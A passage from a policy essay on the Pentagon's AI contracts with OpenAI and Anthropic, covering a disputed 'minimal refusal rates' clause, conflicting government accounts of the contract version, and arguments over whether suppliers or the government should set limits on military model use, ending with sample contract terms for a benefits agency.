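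By OpenAI's own description, it has more technical power over the Pentagon's use of its models than Anthropic had. A supplier can block a request during an operation if it runs a safety stack in the cloud, but not if it has handed over a static copy of the model. The Pentagon therefore excluded Anthropic, which could not do what Michael feared, and signed with OpenAI, which might be able to. The choice makes more sense as a judgment about contract terms and trust than about technology. The Pentagon may also have negotiated undisclosed limits on OpenAI's power to intervene.

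### The disputed words "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon wanted OpenAI's models to refuse fewer requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document labelled version P00003, which the government released under the Freedom of Information Act. The document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate page shows that both parties signed a version labelled P00003 on 6 February.

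OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected those words, and that the signed agreement does not contain them.

The government's account changed. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing marked the document as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and days later said that it was not final and that the correct one would follow. A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That statement would be true even if an earlier version, since replaced, had contained the phrase, but OpenAI's broader denial covers earlier versions too.

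OpenAI confirms that the Pentagon proposed the wording, but the evidence does not establish that OpenAI agreed to it. The signed version, P00003, would show whether it did, and the 27 February amendment might show what replaced the phrase, but the government redacted the text under the same heading. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Even agreed wording would have left much unclear. A low refusal rate could mean that the model no longer declines to discuss explosives with a bomb-disposal team. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought it probably meant few safeguards or none. A useful contract would list the kinds of request the model should answer and those it should still refuse, and require separate measurement of each kind.

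### Who should set the limits

People who side with the Pentagon argue that elected officials, unlike a company's managers, answer to voters for how the armed forces act. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while reserving control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do.

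The argument does not depend on trusting this administration. A company could just as easily restrict uses that most voters support, and a new owner could change its policy. Khlaaf, a critic of the military's use of AI, also worries that private corporations are making decisions in warfare that are the state's responsibility.

One argument for supplier limits is that the other checks are weak. Congress has not written rules for much of what AI makes possible, the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, and secrecy keeps courts, journalists and most legislators from seeing how the Pentagon uses a model. A supplier may be the only outsider able to object. It also knows where its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its proposals on its understanding of how its models behave, and that it was not second-guessing military expertise.

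Suppliers are still an unreliable check on the military, because it pays them. The Intercept notes that OpenAI and Google have both dropped earlier bans on military uses. Anthropic kept its limits at great commercial risk, but it could not have detected a breach. To detect breaches, as OpenAI says it can, a company has to see some of what the military does, which creates the dependence Thayer objects to.

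Both sides accept that the Pentagon can change vendors. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so, and Judge Lin confirmed that it may choose any vendor it likes. The hard question is what each side may do after signing. If the supplier states a limit in advance, the buyer can treat it like any other product specification and go elsewhere if it dislikes the terms. But when the supplier adds a limit in the middle of the work, the buyer loses something it was counting on.

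The benefits agency can write that difference into its order. The integrator would list the requests that the product refuses, and could add to the list only with 30 days' notice. In an emergency, such as an attack on the system, a supplier could block requests at once, but the integrator would have to explain the block within one working day and offer a way to process the affected claims. If the supplier wanted to keep the block longer than ten days, the agency could leave without a termination charge, and the integrator would have to keep the rest of the product running for six months while the agency left.
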